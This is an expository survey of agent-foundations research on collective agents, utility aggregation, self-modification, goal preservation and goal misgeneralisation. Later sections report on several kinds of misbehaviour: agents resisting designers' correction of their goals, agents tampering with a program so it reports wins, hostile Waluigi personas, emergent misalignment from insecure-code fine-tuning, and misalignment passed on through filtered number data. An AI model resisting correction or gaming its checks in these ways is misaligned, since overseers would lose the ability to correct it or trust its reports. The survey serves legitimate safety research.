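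The programme has moved away from fixed formalisms. The position paper, *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, traces the programme's names from High Actuation Spaces through Live Theory and Autostructures to Groundless. Live Theory proposes that AI systems should adapt theories to each context, so a single theorem about all substrates becomes less central. Even sympathetic readers have asked for more detail. Petersen, a philosopher the review lists among the people involved, was "eager to hear the vibes get cashed out more concretely".

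If someone constructs a telic DAG, it will face the same test as the other maps. Reading off a system's goals would have to give the same result before and after moving the system to new hardware. The telic DAG would also need a limit on how flexibly one may read goals into hardware, since otherwise the same one might fit systems with quite different goals.

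## Composite agents in agent foundations

A map between levels of description can also connect many agents in a detailed model to a single agent that stands for all of them in a coarse model. If corresponding interventions on the two models have matching effects, the coarse model predicts what the group does, which is some reason to call the group an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns this idea into a definition. Other researchers in agent foundations start from the members and ask what goal the group would have, or what it could do.

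### When a group acts as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues work with causal games, which are causal models where some variables are decisions. The model also includes each variable's mechanism, the rule that sets its value. A decision's mechanism is a strategy. A mechanism counts as an agent with a given utility function if it responds rationally to every possible setting of the other mechanisms, usually by choosing a best response. Any mechanism passes this test if its utility function is constant, so a non-trivial agent must also behave differently in at least two of those settings.

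Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic's goal is to predict the reward for each action accurately. The actor's goal is to choose the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither has the goal of getting a high actual reward, but together they make the same choices as a single agent that maximises actual reward. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 3. An accurate critic predicts this, so the actor chooses B. If A's reward rises to 5, the critic's predictions change and the actor switches to A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the one-agent model is a valid abstraction of the two-agent model.

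Here the whole system has a goal that neither the actor nor the critic has. This matters for safety because an agent that maximises reward may have an incentive to manipulate its surroundings, and a standard graphical test finds no such incentive in either part. However, the result holds only if the critic is accurate. If the critic predicted a reward of 4 for A when A earned 1, the actor would choose A, and the one-agent model would predict the wrong choice.

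Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a candidate collective agent is at most a trivial agent if its mechanisms never respond to changes in other mechanisms and the coarse model keeps every distinction in what the candidate observes. A network with frozen weights seems to fit this description, since its rule for turning inputs into outputs stays the same even if the rules of its environment change. To call it an agent in this sense, one has to include the training that would have given it different weights in a different environment.

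In practice a group may behave only approximately like an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their own country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in each country's preferences. They then predicted pollution by treating each country as one agent, and compared their errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the original outcome. Their errors were 95.0% smaller under a voting rule that charges people for the effects of their votes on others, and 88.6% smaller under median voting. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for the whole country, their errors were 9.3% larger. The larger errors in the last case could be partly because the translation was hard to learn, and all three results depend on the form of utility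 function that the researchers chose for a country.

### Adding up utilities

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a group's utility function can have only one form. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the theorem using very little mathematics. It concerns prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. It requires the members and the group to rank prospects by expected utility, which in turn rests on four axioms:

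- Any two prospects are comparable.
- The ranking is transitive.
- Adding the same chance of a third prospect to two others doesn't change which is better.
- If one prospect is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is better than the middle one, and some other gamble is worse.

The remaining condition, Ex-Ante Pareto, connects the group to its members. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, the group must rank it at least as high, and if it is also better for someone, the group must rank it higher. The theorem then says that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

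U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

To see why, suppose that two members can each get a prize or nothing, and set the group's utility U to 0 if neither gets one. In one coin toss, heads gives both members a prize and tails gives neither one. In another, heads gives a prize only to the first member and tails only to the second. Each member has a 50% chance of a prize either way, so Ex-Ante Pareto makes the group indifferent between the tosses. The tosses must therefore have the same expected utility for the group, so U(both) = U(first only) + U(second only). When only one member's outcome varies, the group's ranking must follow that member's, so each term is the member's own utility times a constant, which is the member's weight.

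The parts and the whole then have the same kind of goal, as Kulveit requires. But the members' preferences don't determine the weights, so someone has to decide how much one member's gain counts relative to another's, as with pairs of players in open games.

Ex-Ante Pareto is the condition of Harsanyi's theorem that fails when members act independently. If we infer a pair's preferences from what it does in the prisoner's dilemma, it prefers (D, D) to (C, C), even though (C, C) is better for both players. No positive weights on the players' utilities can produce this preference. The theorem therefore applies only to groups that already have a shared ranking consistent with their members' preferences. An open game can be used to compute what independent members do without assuming such a ranking.

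Two later results relax Harsanyi's conditions. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that if the Pareto conditions fail by at most a given amount, the group's utility differs from some weighted sum by at most half that amount. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon) allows members and groups that can't compare every pair of prospects. Each member or group then has a set of utility functions instead of one, and a set of aggregation rules connects the members to the group. Neither result helps much with the dilemma, in which the players can compare all the outcomes and the pair's behaviour goes against a strong preference they share.

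### Pooling distributions over outcomes

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) applies a similar sum to the inside of a neural network. The paper represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the possible next words in a text, and takes the logarithm of each probability as the agent's utility. This definition of utility follows active inference, in which an agent predicts the outcomes it wants and acts to bring them about. It also fits how language models learn, since training maximises the log-probability of the training text. Equating log-probability with utility is debatable, because a system can confidently predict an outcome without wanting it.

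Agents combine by weighted logarithmic pooling:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

The weights β add up to 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of utilities, so pooling is Harsanyi's formula followed by a conversion back into probabilities. A network pools this way if it adds scores from several components and then turns the total into probabilities with softmax.

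For example, suppose two agents with equal weights have the distributions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Multiplying their probabilities for each outcome and taking square roots gives about 0.245, 0.3 and 0.245, which normalise to (0.31, 0.38, 0.31). The composite favours the middle outcome, which neither member ranks first. This preference is new, but anyone who knows the members' full distributions, and not just their favourites, can compute it.

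Lee and colleagues say that a member benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under the composite's distribution than under its own. The gain is

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ]

where each E is an average over the distribution in its subscript. The table gives the gain for two pairs of agents, using natural logarithms.

| Members | Composite | Gain for each member |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.31, 0.38, 0.31) | −0.43 |
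| (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.9, 0.01, 0.09) | (0.94, 0.03, 0.03) | +0.04 |

The second pair agree on a favourite and differ only in their second choice. Each almost vetoes the other's second choice, so the composite chooses the shared favourite more often than either member would alone. Lee and colleagues prove that such groups exist for any number of members if there are at least three outcomes.

With two outcomes, one member can't gain without another losing, because the pooled probability always lies between the members' probabilities. If one agent says "yes" 60% of the time and another 90%, the composite says it about 79% of the time, which is better for the first and worse for the second. If one leans towards "yes" and the other towards "no", both lose. Linear pooling, which averages the probabilities, can't benefit everyone either, however many outcomes there are. It amounts to choosing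 one member at random to decide, the rule that did worst in Jørgensen and colleagues' simulation.

For some groups, no choice of weights benefits every member. The first pair in the table is an example, because each member does worse the more weight the other gets.

These gains also depend on how a member would act alone. Lee and colleagues assume that a member acting alone samples from its own distribution, so an agent with (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) chooses its favourite only 90% of the time. If it always chose its favourite, no composite could improve on that. A composite can also serve its members poorly. Both members of the first pair would prefer always getting the middle outcome, but the composite chooses it only 38% of the time.

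### Taking an agent apart

Pooling is consistent under nesting. If we replace a member with subagents that pool to the same distribution, and divide its weight among them in proportion to their weights in that pool, the composite stays the same. Category theorists would describe this with an operad, a structure that specifies how several components can combine into one and how such combinations nest.

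The decomposition isn't unique, though. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent with positive probabilities is the pool of any number of distinct subagents, for any weights of which at least two are positive. We can also fix several subagents in advance and find others that complete the pool. To write P as the equally weighted pool of a chosen agent Q and one other agent, we find the other by squaring P's probabilities, dividing them by Q's, and rescaling. For example, (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) is the pool of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), which favors the second outcome, and an agent that chooses the first outcome more than 99.8% of the time. Many other pairs give the same pool, so we can't determine from the network's outputs which subagents it contains, or whether it contains any.

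The example also illustrates their theorem that a member's gain need not extend to its own subagents. The agent (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) gains 0.04 by joining the second pair in the table, but its subagent (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) loses about 1.6 under that composite. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit hopes for a theory that can express a superagent being kind to its subagents. One candidate is a rule that every member must gain, but it protects only the agents at the level where we apply it.

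Lee and colleagues also show that if all the members of a composite gain, every distribution close enough to the composite's is also a pool in which all the members gain. The composite therefore still has a mutually beneficial decomposition after a small enough training update. But the proof works by adjusting the members' distributions to fit the new composite, so it doesn't show that the same subagents persist with the same goals.

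### Personas in language models

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to be helpful, say, can make it easier to bring out a hostile character. (Waluigi is the villainous counterpart of Luigi, a hero in Nintendo's games.) They treat the model's personas as members of a pool and increase the weight of the helpful one, Luigi, by δ. For small changes in the weights, the change in the log-probability of an outcome o is approximately

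Δβ₁v₁(o) + … + Δβₙvₙ(o)

where vᵢ(o) is persona i's log-probability for o minus its average under the composite.

If the model's behaviour must change by less than the extra weight on Luigi would change it, something has to cancel part of Luigi's effect. Either personas that resemble Luigi lose weight, or personas that oppose Luigi gain it. Lee and colleagues prove that if the personas resembling Luigi don't lose weight and only one persona opposes Luigi, that persona's weight must rise.

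The argument here depends mostly on the requirement that behaviour barely changes. This requirement is motivated by fine-tuning, which often penalises divergence from the original model. But training could also keep this penalty low by giving Luigi less extra weight, and then nothing would need to cancel it out.

According to a further theorem, under a fixed limit on how much the model may change, deliberately bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad outcomes more, to a first approximation, than only reinforcing the helpful persona. This is a mathematical result about small changes, not evidence that the method would work on a real model. Lee and colleagues call the analysis a theoretical baseline and say that "persona" is a heuristic name for a component of the probability model, which need not match any circuit in the network. Because decompositions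 aren't unique, a Waluigi may appear in one but not in another.

### Cartesian frames

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) starts from what agents can do and leaves out utilities. A frame over a set of possible worlds W consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of states of the environment, and a function that gives the world a·e resulting from option a in state e. A frame is a table with a row for each option and a column for each state.

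Suppose Ana and Ben each hold a key to a vault, which opens only if both turn their keys while the power is on. The team's frame has four rows, one for each combination of their choices, and two columns, for power on and power off. Ana's frame has two rows, "turn" and "don't turn", and four columns, because Ben's choice is now part of the environment.

A morphism from a frame (A, E) to a frame (B, F) consists of a function g from A to B and a function h from F back to E, such that

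a·h(f) = g(a)·f

for every option a in A and every state f in F. One function goes forward between the agents and the other goes backward between the environments, much as in a lens. Frames and their morphisms form a category, and mathematicians already knew its objects as Chu spaces. So here agent foundations and category theory overlap completely.

The definition of a subagent uses a frame, ⊥, whose agent picks a world and whose environment has only one state. Each state of C's environment gives a morphism from C to ⊥, which sends every option to the world it leads to in that state. C is a subagent of D if each of these morphisms factors through D, meaning that it equals a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥. For example, suppose Ben turns his key and the power is on. The morphism from Ana's frame to the team's sends "turn" to "both turn", which opens the vault, and "don't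 turn" to "only Ben turns", which leaves it shut. The morphisms for the other three states also factor this way, so Ana is a subagent of the team.

Subagents come in two basic kinds. A multiplicative subagent is like Ana, a team member whose choices combine with the other members' choices to determine the team's action. An additive subagent faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options, like a team that has promised never to open the vault. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent relation combines the two. The larger agent first gives up some of its options, and then some of its remaining choices become part of the environment. An agent that has made a commitment is an additive subagent of its earlier self, so additive subagents can also model how one agent loses options over time, though not how its goals change.

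Frames can also be moved to a coarser level of description. A function from detailed worlds to coarse ones gives a functor between the two categories of frames. This functor replaces each detailed world in a frame's table with its coarse counterpart. If C is a subagent of D, it remains one after the relabelling, because relabelling the worlds doesn't affect how C's options contribute to D's.

But the difference between a member and a team can disappear. Garrabrant and colleagues usually treat frames as equivalent if deleting duplicate rows and columns makes them match. If the worlds record only whether the vault is open, three of the team's rows are identical, and so are three of Ana's columns. Deleting the duplicates leaves the same two-by-two table for both, with one entry "open" and the other three "shut". Ana and the team are then equivalent, and each is a subagent of the other. If the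 worlds also record who turned which key, the two frames stay distinct. Open games similarly lose information about how many players they have.

This example confirms Kulveit's objection that frames represent actions better than goals. Ana's frame is the same whether she wants the vault open or is a spy who wants it to stay shut, and she is a subagent of the team in either case. Garrabrant and colleagues ask whether the subagents' values agree with the larger agent's, and how much disagreement the larger agent can tolerate, but they leave these questions for later work.

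One could add goals by borrowing selection functions from open games. Each column of a frame is a function from options to worlds, which is the kind of input a selection function takes. However, an agent usually has to choose without knowing which column it faces, so it also needs beliefs about the environment. Garrabrant and colleagues also leave probabilities to future work, and expect utilities to be easier to add.

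### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, who worked with Lee and Kondor on pooling, has a more ambitious aim: a scale-free theory of agency that would apply equally to a person's drives, the person, companies, and countries. In an early post, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo connected the idea to how AI systems might protect their existing goals instead of converging on a single simple one. Ngo's later proposal treats every sophisticated agent as a coalition of subagents that cooperate and compete, and may themselves be coalitions.

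Ngo's first argument for this is that Harsanyi's composite is too rigid. Suppose that Alice and Bob each have utility proportional to the amount of cake they get. Whoever has more weight in the weighted sum gets all the cake. With equal weights, the composite is indifferent between all ways of dividing the cake, so the slightest incentive could lead it to give everything to one of them. It can't value fairness, because the weighted sum has no term for it. Tossing a coin would be fair, but an agent that maximises expected utility can't prefer the toss to both of its possible results, and the loser would have a reason to break the agreement.

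Members can also gain by misrepresenting what they want, including under logarithmic pooling. If the first member of the pair (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) exaggerates its preferences to (0.78, 0.20, 0.02), the composite changes from (0.31, 0.38, 0.31) to about (0.44, 0.39, 0.17), and that member's favourite now ranks first.

Ngo therefore suggests that members agree on an incentive-compatible procedure, one that each member does best by following honestly. For example, Alice cuts the cake and Bob chooses a piece. Members would bargain over procedures instead of outcomes because they can't foresee every decision they will face. But a procedure need not have any beliefs or goals of its own, which brings back Kulveit's problem of agents that combine into a "contract".

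The proposal tries to solve this by also starting from active inference, where goals are beliefs so rigid that the agent changes the world to fit them. Ngo objects that active inference doesn't account for strategic conflict between goals within one agent. When subagents disagree, the usual method averages their predictions, weighted by confidence, which rewards exaggeration. Ngo would replace the average with a prediction market for beliefs, auctions for the right to carry out a plan, and voting for values. The market's prices would then be the composite agent's beliefs, and the result of the vote would set its goals. Ngo hypothesises that utility maximisers that bargained well would often settle on roughly this procedure.

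No theorem supports this hypothesis yet. Proving one would require a model of how subagents bargain over procedures, and conditions under which they reach the same one. So far, a subagent is defined only as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals, so a lower standard of consistency gives fewer, larger subagents. The division into subagents also has to stop somewhere. Ngo expects it to end with simple agents of narrow scope, such as one that picks up a cup, but where it ends is still a matter of judgement.

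It is also doubtful whether every capable agent is a coalition. A chess engine can play well by searching ahead with a fixed scoring rule, and it has no obvious subagents. Ngo answers that chess is simple enough to plan in great detail. In most of the world, an agent benefits from having a part that can predict that a plan will fail, even if that part can't explain why in the plan's own terms. Still, a coalition that works well may be hard to distinguish from a single agent. A Portuguese man o' war looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of specialised organisms, and behavioural tests alone might not reveal this.

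A scale-free theory also needs procedures that give the same result however the members are grouped. Majority voting doesn't. If nine people vote together, a minority of four loses. But if they vote in three groups of three, and each group casts one vote, the four can win by taking two groups 2–1. Random ballots, which Ngo favours for values, avoid this problem. If we choose a group with probability proportional to its size and then choose one of its voters at random, each voter has the same chance as if we had chosen directly from all nine. But if everyone votes for their own favourite, a random ballot is again the random dictator, which can't make all the members better off in Lee and colleagues' model. Ngo hopes that members would bargain and switch their votes to compromises, and a formal version of the theory would have to show when they do.

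## Goals under self-modification and further training

An AI system can choose to change its goal by rewriting its own code or building a successor, or a training process can change the goal by changing the system. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action leave out the first possibility because they place the agent outside its environment, so it never has to reason about itself or its parts.

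### When can an agent approve its successor?

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines a set of properties as tiling if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time. The term comes from comparing properties that repeat over time to tiles that repeat across a floor. The tiling problem is to find designs whose properties tile.

A successor is mostly worth building if it can find solutions that its builder can't, so an agent shouldn't have to work out everything a successor will do before approving it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who studied this problem in 2013, therefore required the agent to rely on general facts about how its successor makes decisions.

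Their agents act on proofs. Suppose a parent agent uses a theory T, meaning a set of axioms and rules that includes arithmetic, and takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It considers building a child that follows the same rule and also uses T. To approve the child, the parent could try to argue as follows:

1. The child takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
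2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every action the child takes is safe.

The parent can verify the first step by reading the child's code, but the argument fails at the second step. Here □φ means "T proves φ". By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ. The parent can therefore establish the second step for an action only if T already proves that the action is safe, so it must again check the child's actions one by one. If T proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

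The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → φ.

- Suppose □L. Then T proves □L → φ, because that is equivalent to L. T also proves □L, because it can verify its own proof of L. Together these give □φ. T can carry out this whole argument, so it proves □L → □φ.
- If T also proves □φ → φ, it proves □L → φ, which is equivalent to L.
- T has now proved L, so it also proves □L. From □L and □L → φ, it proves φ.

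This is the Löbian obstacle. It applies even to an exact copy, because the agent can't affirm that its own reasoning was sound before the modification (Weaver, 2013, *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*).

The parent can approve a child with a weaker theory. For example, a parent whose theory is T plus an axiom that T is reliable can approve a child that uses T. But that child can then approve only a child whose theory is weaker still. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes the resulting sequence of agents, each with a theory that proves less than its parent's. Adding more axioms at the start postpones the problem but doesn't remove it.

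### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. The first uses an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each with an axiom that the next one's proofs are reliable. This alone leads to a contradiction, because T₀ can renumber its own proofs as proofs in T₁ and so prove that its own proofs are reliable. They therefore make the axiom of Tₙ apply only if the number n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard theory of sets. T₀ can prove this condition for any particular n but not for all n, which blocks the renumbering. But T₀ then proves that ZF is inconsistent, which is an odd belief for a rational agent.

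The second construction adds an unknown number k. If k is positive, a proof of φ implies φ with k replaced by k − 1. So if a child proves that an action is safe for k steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for k − 1 steps. The theory is consistent for every value of k, so from outside we can make k as large as we like. But it isn't clear what k should mean to the agent.

Other approaches change the logic. Weaver adds a predicate for statements an agent may assert, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. The paper also shows that several standard logics, which underlie most models of agency in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referential sentences.

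Hibbard objects that AI has recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. This makes proof-based agents a poor model of current systems and may make the obstacle less important. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and others introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It mainly requires that nobody with limited computing power can easily find bets that make a guaranteed profit from these probabilities. It handles some of the self-reference that tiling needs, but it doesn't supply a rule for choosing actions, and its early beliefs can be almost anything.

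Demski and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility under updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start. If only outward behaviour affects utility, every self-modifying policy has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This theorem is easy to prove but explains little about trust, because the agent makes no later decisions it would need to trust.

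UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other press is red, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it presses red. The agent would gain by modifying itself to press green both times.

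The main theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes that such problems don't arise, that each self-modification changes only one response, and that no self-modification can force others. Its strongest assumption is that the agent values its future choice at least as highly as the best action available, even if it doesn't yet know which action it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption by showing that any error in this estimate carries over to the result without growing. If the agent undervalues its future choice by at most 0.1, a self-modification can look better than the alternatives by at most 0.1. For the agent to trust itself fully, learning would have to shrink this error to zero for all the modifications at once.

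In these theorems, a self-modification changes what the agent does in some situation but not its utility function. The theorems give conditions under which an agent has no reason to override its later choices, but they don't cover an agent that can change what it values.

### When an agent keeps its utility function

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future self still pursues it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

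In one example, a chess-playing agent discovers a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns the maximum value, 1. Suppose its current utility function assigns 1 to a win and 0 to anything else, and the agent wins 60% of its games. After the change, it would win only 10% because it would no longer have any reason to play well.

| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of changing it |
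|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | By its current utility function, assuming it will play as it does now | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | By its current utility function, predicting how it will actually play | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, and the ignorant agent is indifferent and might make it by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts is also optimal under the original utility function, at least in the situations that arise.

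The theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it and what each modification would do. It also does not rule out other forms of cheating. A realistic chess agent won't change its utility function, but it might change the chess program so that the program reports wins.

Keeping a goal also isn't always desirable. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the utility function to improve as the agent learns, the agent will have an incentive to stop learning.

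Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model, which is a more basic limitation for neural networks. An agent that uses Q-learning changes how it responds to a given state, but Everitt and colleagues treat it as following one fixed policy that takes its whole history as input. They also consider only changes the agent makes itself. A network in training usually doesn't choose its weight updates, so even one that would refuse a change to its goal might not get the chance.

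### Goals that training selects

Training selects weights that do well on the training objective, but the resulting network may pursue something else. AI safety researchers call the network a mesa-optimiser if it itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, which need not be the training objective. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system remains competent in new situations but pursues an objective that matched the intended one only during training.

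A model with two weights can show how this mismatch can arise, although it is too simple to search for anything. Suppose a robot should move towards its charger. Its inputs are the direction of an exit sign, x, and the direction of the charger, y, each −1 for left and 1 for right. It computes w₁x + w₂y and moves left if the result is negative and right if it is positive. The desired output is y. In every training example the sign is next to the charger, so x = y.

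With squared error, the slopes for the two weights are then identical, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same. Training stops when they add up to 1.

| Starting weights (w₁, w₂) | Trained weights | Output when sign and charger are both on the right | Output when the sign is on the left and the charger on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
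| (0.6, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.3) | 1 | −0.4 |
| (0.2, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.7) | 1 | 0.4 |

Both robots have zero training error. When the sign and the charger are in different directions, one robot follows the sign and the other goes to the charger.

Gradient descent is a functor from architectures to learners, but this doesn't rule out such a mismatch. The functor takes a parametrised map, an error function and a step size, all of which are the same for both robots, so it assigns them the same update rule. The robots differ because they started with different weights and the training data never separated the sign from the charger. Neither the weights nor the data are inputs to the functor, so its composition law holds whatever objective the trained network ends up with.

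### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments indicate that further training can change a language model's behaviour well beyond the training task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on responses containing code with security vulnerabilities. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code but also began to give toxic and problematic responses to general prompts. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, didn't appear after fine-tuning on secure code or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. The latter result suggests that the code's apparent purpose matters as well as its flaws.

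*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested four model families, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. For each family, it compared the original model with one version fine-tuned on insecure code and another fine-tuned on secure code by the same procedure. Each model answered eight open-ended prompts 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment. Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the alignment score in all four families.

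This is good evidence that the effect isn't specific to one company's models. But eight prompts cover only a small range of behaviour, and because the scores measure only what a model writes, we can't tell from them whether it has acquired a new objective or, for example, is imitating a different kind of character.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) later studied where the effect comes from. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, they report that misalignment varied across questions, and that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. The broad effect of narrow training therefore seems to depend partly on the model's starting point, as it did for the robots. Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but was better aligned in general, and found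 no strong examples.

Misalignment can also pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it generate number sequences, and removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned, even though inspecting them would probably have revealed no sign of a bad objective.

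### Lawvere's fixed-point theorem

Category theory does have a general result about self-reference, which William Lawvere published in 1969. Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, first explains it using a table. The rows and columns have the same labels, from a set A, and the entries E(a, x) belong to a set B. Suppose that every function from A to B appears as a row. For any function g from B to B, define h(x) = g(E(x, x)), which applies g to the entries on the diagonal. Some row a must be h, so

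E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a))

and g leaves the entry E(a, a) unchanged. Lawvere's theorem extends this to any category with finite products, which are a way of pairing objects.

Mathematicians often use the theorem in reverse. The function that swaps 0 and 1 leaves neither unchanged, so no table of 0s and 1s can contain every function as a row. This gives Cantor's theorem that a set always has more subsets than elements. Similar diagonal arguments show that no program can decide whether every program halts and produce self-referential sentences like the L in Löb's theorem. Each application needs its own proof that the table can represent the relevant functions, and Higuchi emphasises that the categorical notation doesn't provide one.

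*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) uses a diagonal argument to prove that no gate can accept all the genuine improvements an AI system proposes to itself and nothing else. A gate is a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. Suppose the current agent fails at some task. A candidate successor can contain code that runs the gate on the candidate itself, then fails at the task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it, so either answer is wrong. The paper proves the same result for randomised gates that err at most a third of the time.

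The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, provided that some program scores higher than another. So it also applies to a gate meant to accept exactly those updates that keep a goal, if having the goal depends only on behaviour. A candidate could keep the goal if rejected and abandon it if accepted.

The theorem rules out a gate that accepts every good update and no bad ones. Safe gates are still possible, since a gate that rejects every update never accepts a bad one. If we limit the running time and the number of candidates, a program can simulate every candidate and find one that improves a bounded score, if one exists. But Moser and colleagues also construct a chain of updates in which the bounded score rises at every step while the true score falls.

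### The converse problem

Garrabrant wanted to use Lawvere's theorem in the positive direction. In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017), each agent observes one other agent and chooses between two actions, possibly at random. A policy is a function from the space of agents X to the interval [0, 1] that gives the probability of the first action. Garrabrant required policies to be continuous, so that a small change in the observed agent causes only a small change in the response. He asked whether some space X has a continuous map onto the space of continuous policies, which would mean that every such policy belongs to some agent.

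The usual diagonal argument doesn't rule this out, because it needs a function with no fixed point, and by Brouwer's theorem every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. (On a circle, rotation has no fixed point, so the corresponding question has a negative answer.) A positive answer would have made this case of Brouwer's theorem a consequence of Lawvere's, connecting the mathematics of self-reference with the fixed-point theorems that game theorists use to prove that Nash equilibria exist.

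*Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere* (McCallum, 2020) proves from the standard axioms of set theory that no such space exists. A weaker version works if the agents have one notion of closeness when they act and a coarser one when others observe them.

Neither result concerns goals, because an agent in this problem is only a policy. The continuity requirement also excludes some simple goals. As a reply to Garrabrant's post pointed out, an agent that wants to match another player's coin should choose tails when the other's chance of heads is below ½ and heads when it is above ½. This policy jumps at ½, so it isn't continuous.

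### Maps from before an update to after it

A more direct approach is to look for a structure-preserving map from a system before an update to the same system after it. The transition functors of memory evolutive systems track components this way, and the maps between learners in the category Learn translate one set of parameters into another. The question is whether any such map can also preserve a goal.

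The map that swaps a robot's two weights, so that (0.7, 0.3) becomes (0.3, 0.7), illustrates the difficulty. It preserves every output on the training data, because only the sum of the weights matters there. It also commutes with training, because swapping the weights and then updating them gives the same result as updating and then swapping. Yet it turns a robot that follows the sign into one that goes to the charger.

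We could require the map to preserve outputs on all possible inputs, including those where the sign and the charger are in different directions. This would rule out the swap, as it should, but it would also rule out ordinary training. For example, moving from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.3) raises the output from 0.8 to 1 when the sign and the charger are both on the right, which makes the robot better at what it was already doing. To allow this change and forbid the swap, someone has to specify which differences in behaviour count as a change of goal, and neither functors nor natural transformations do that.
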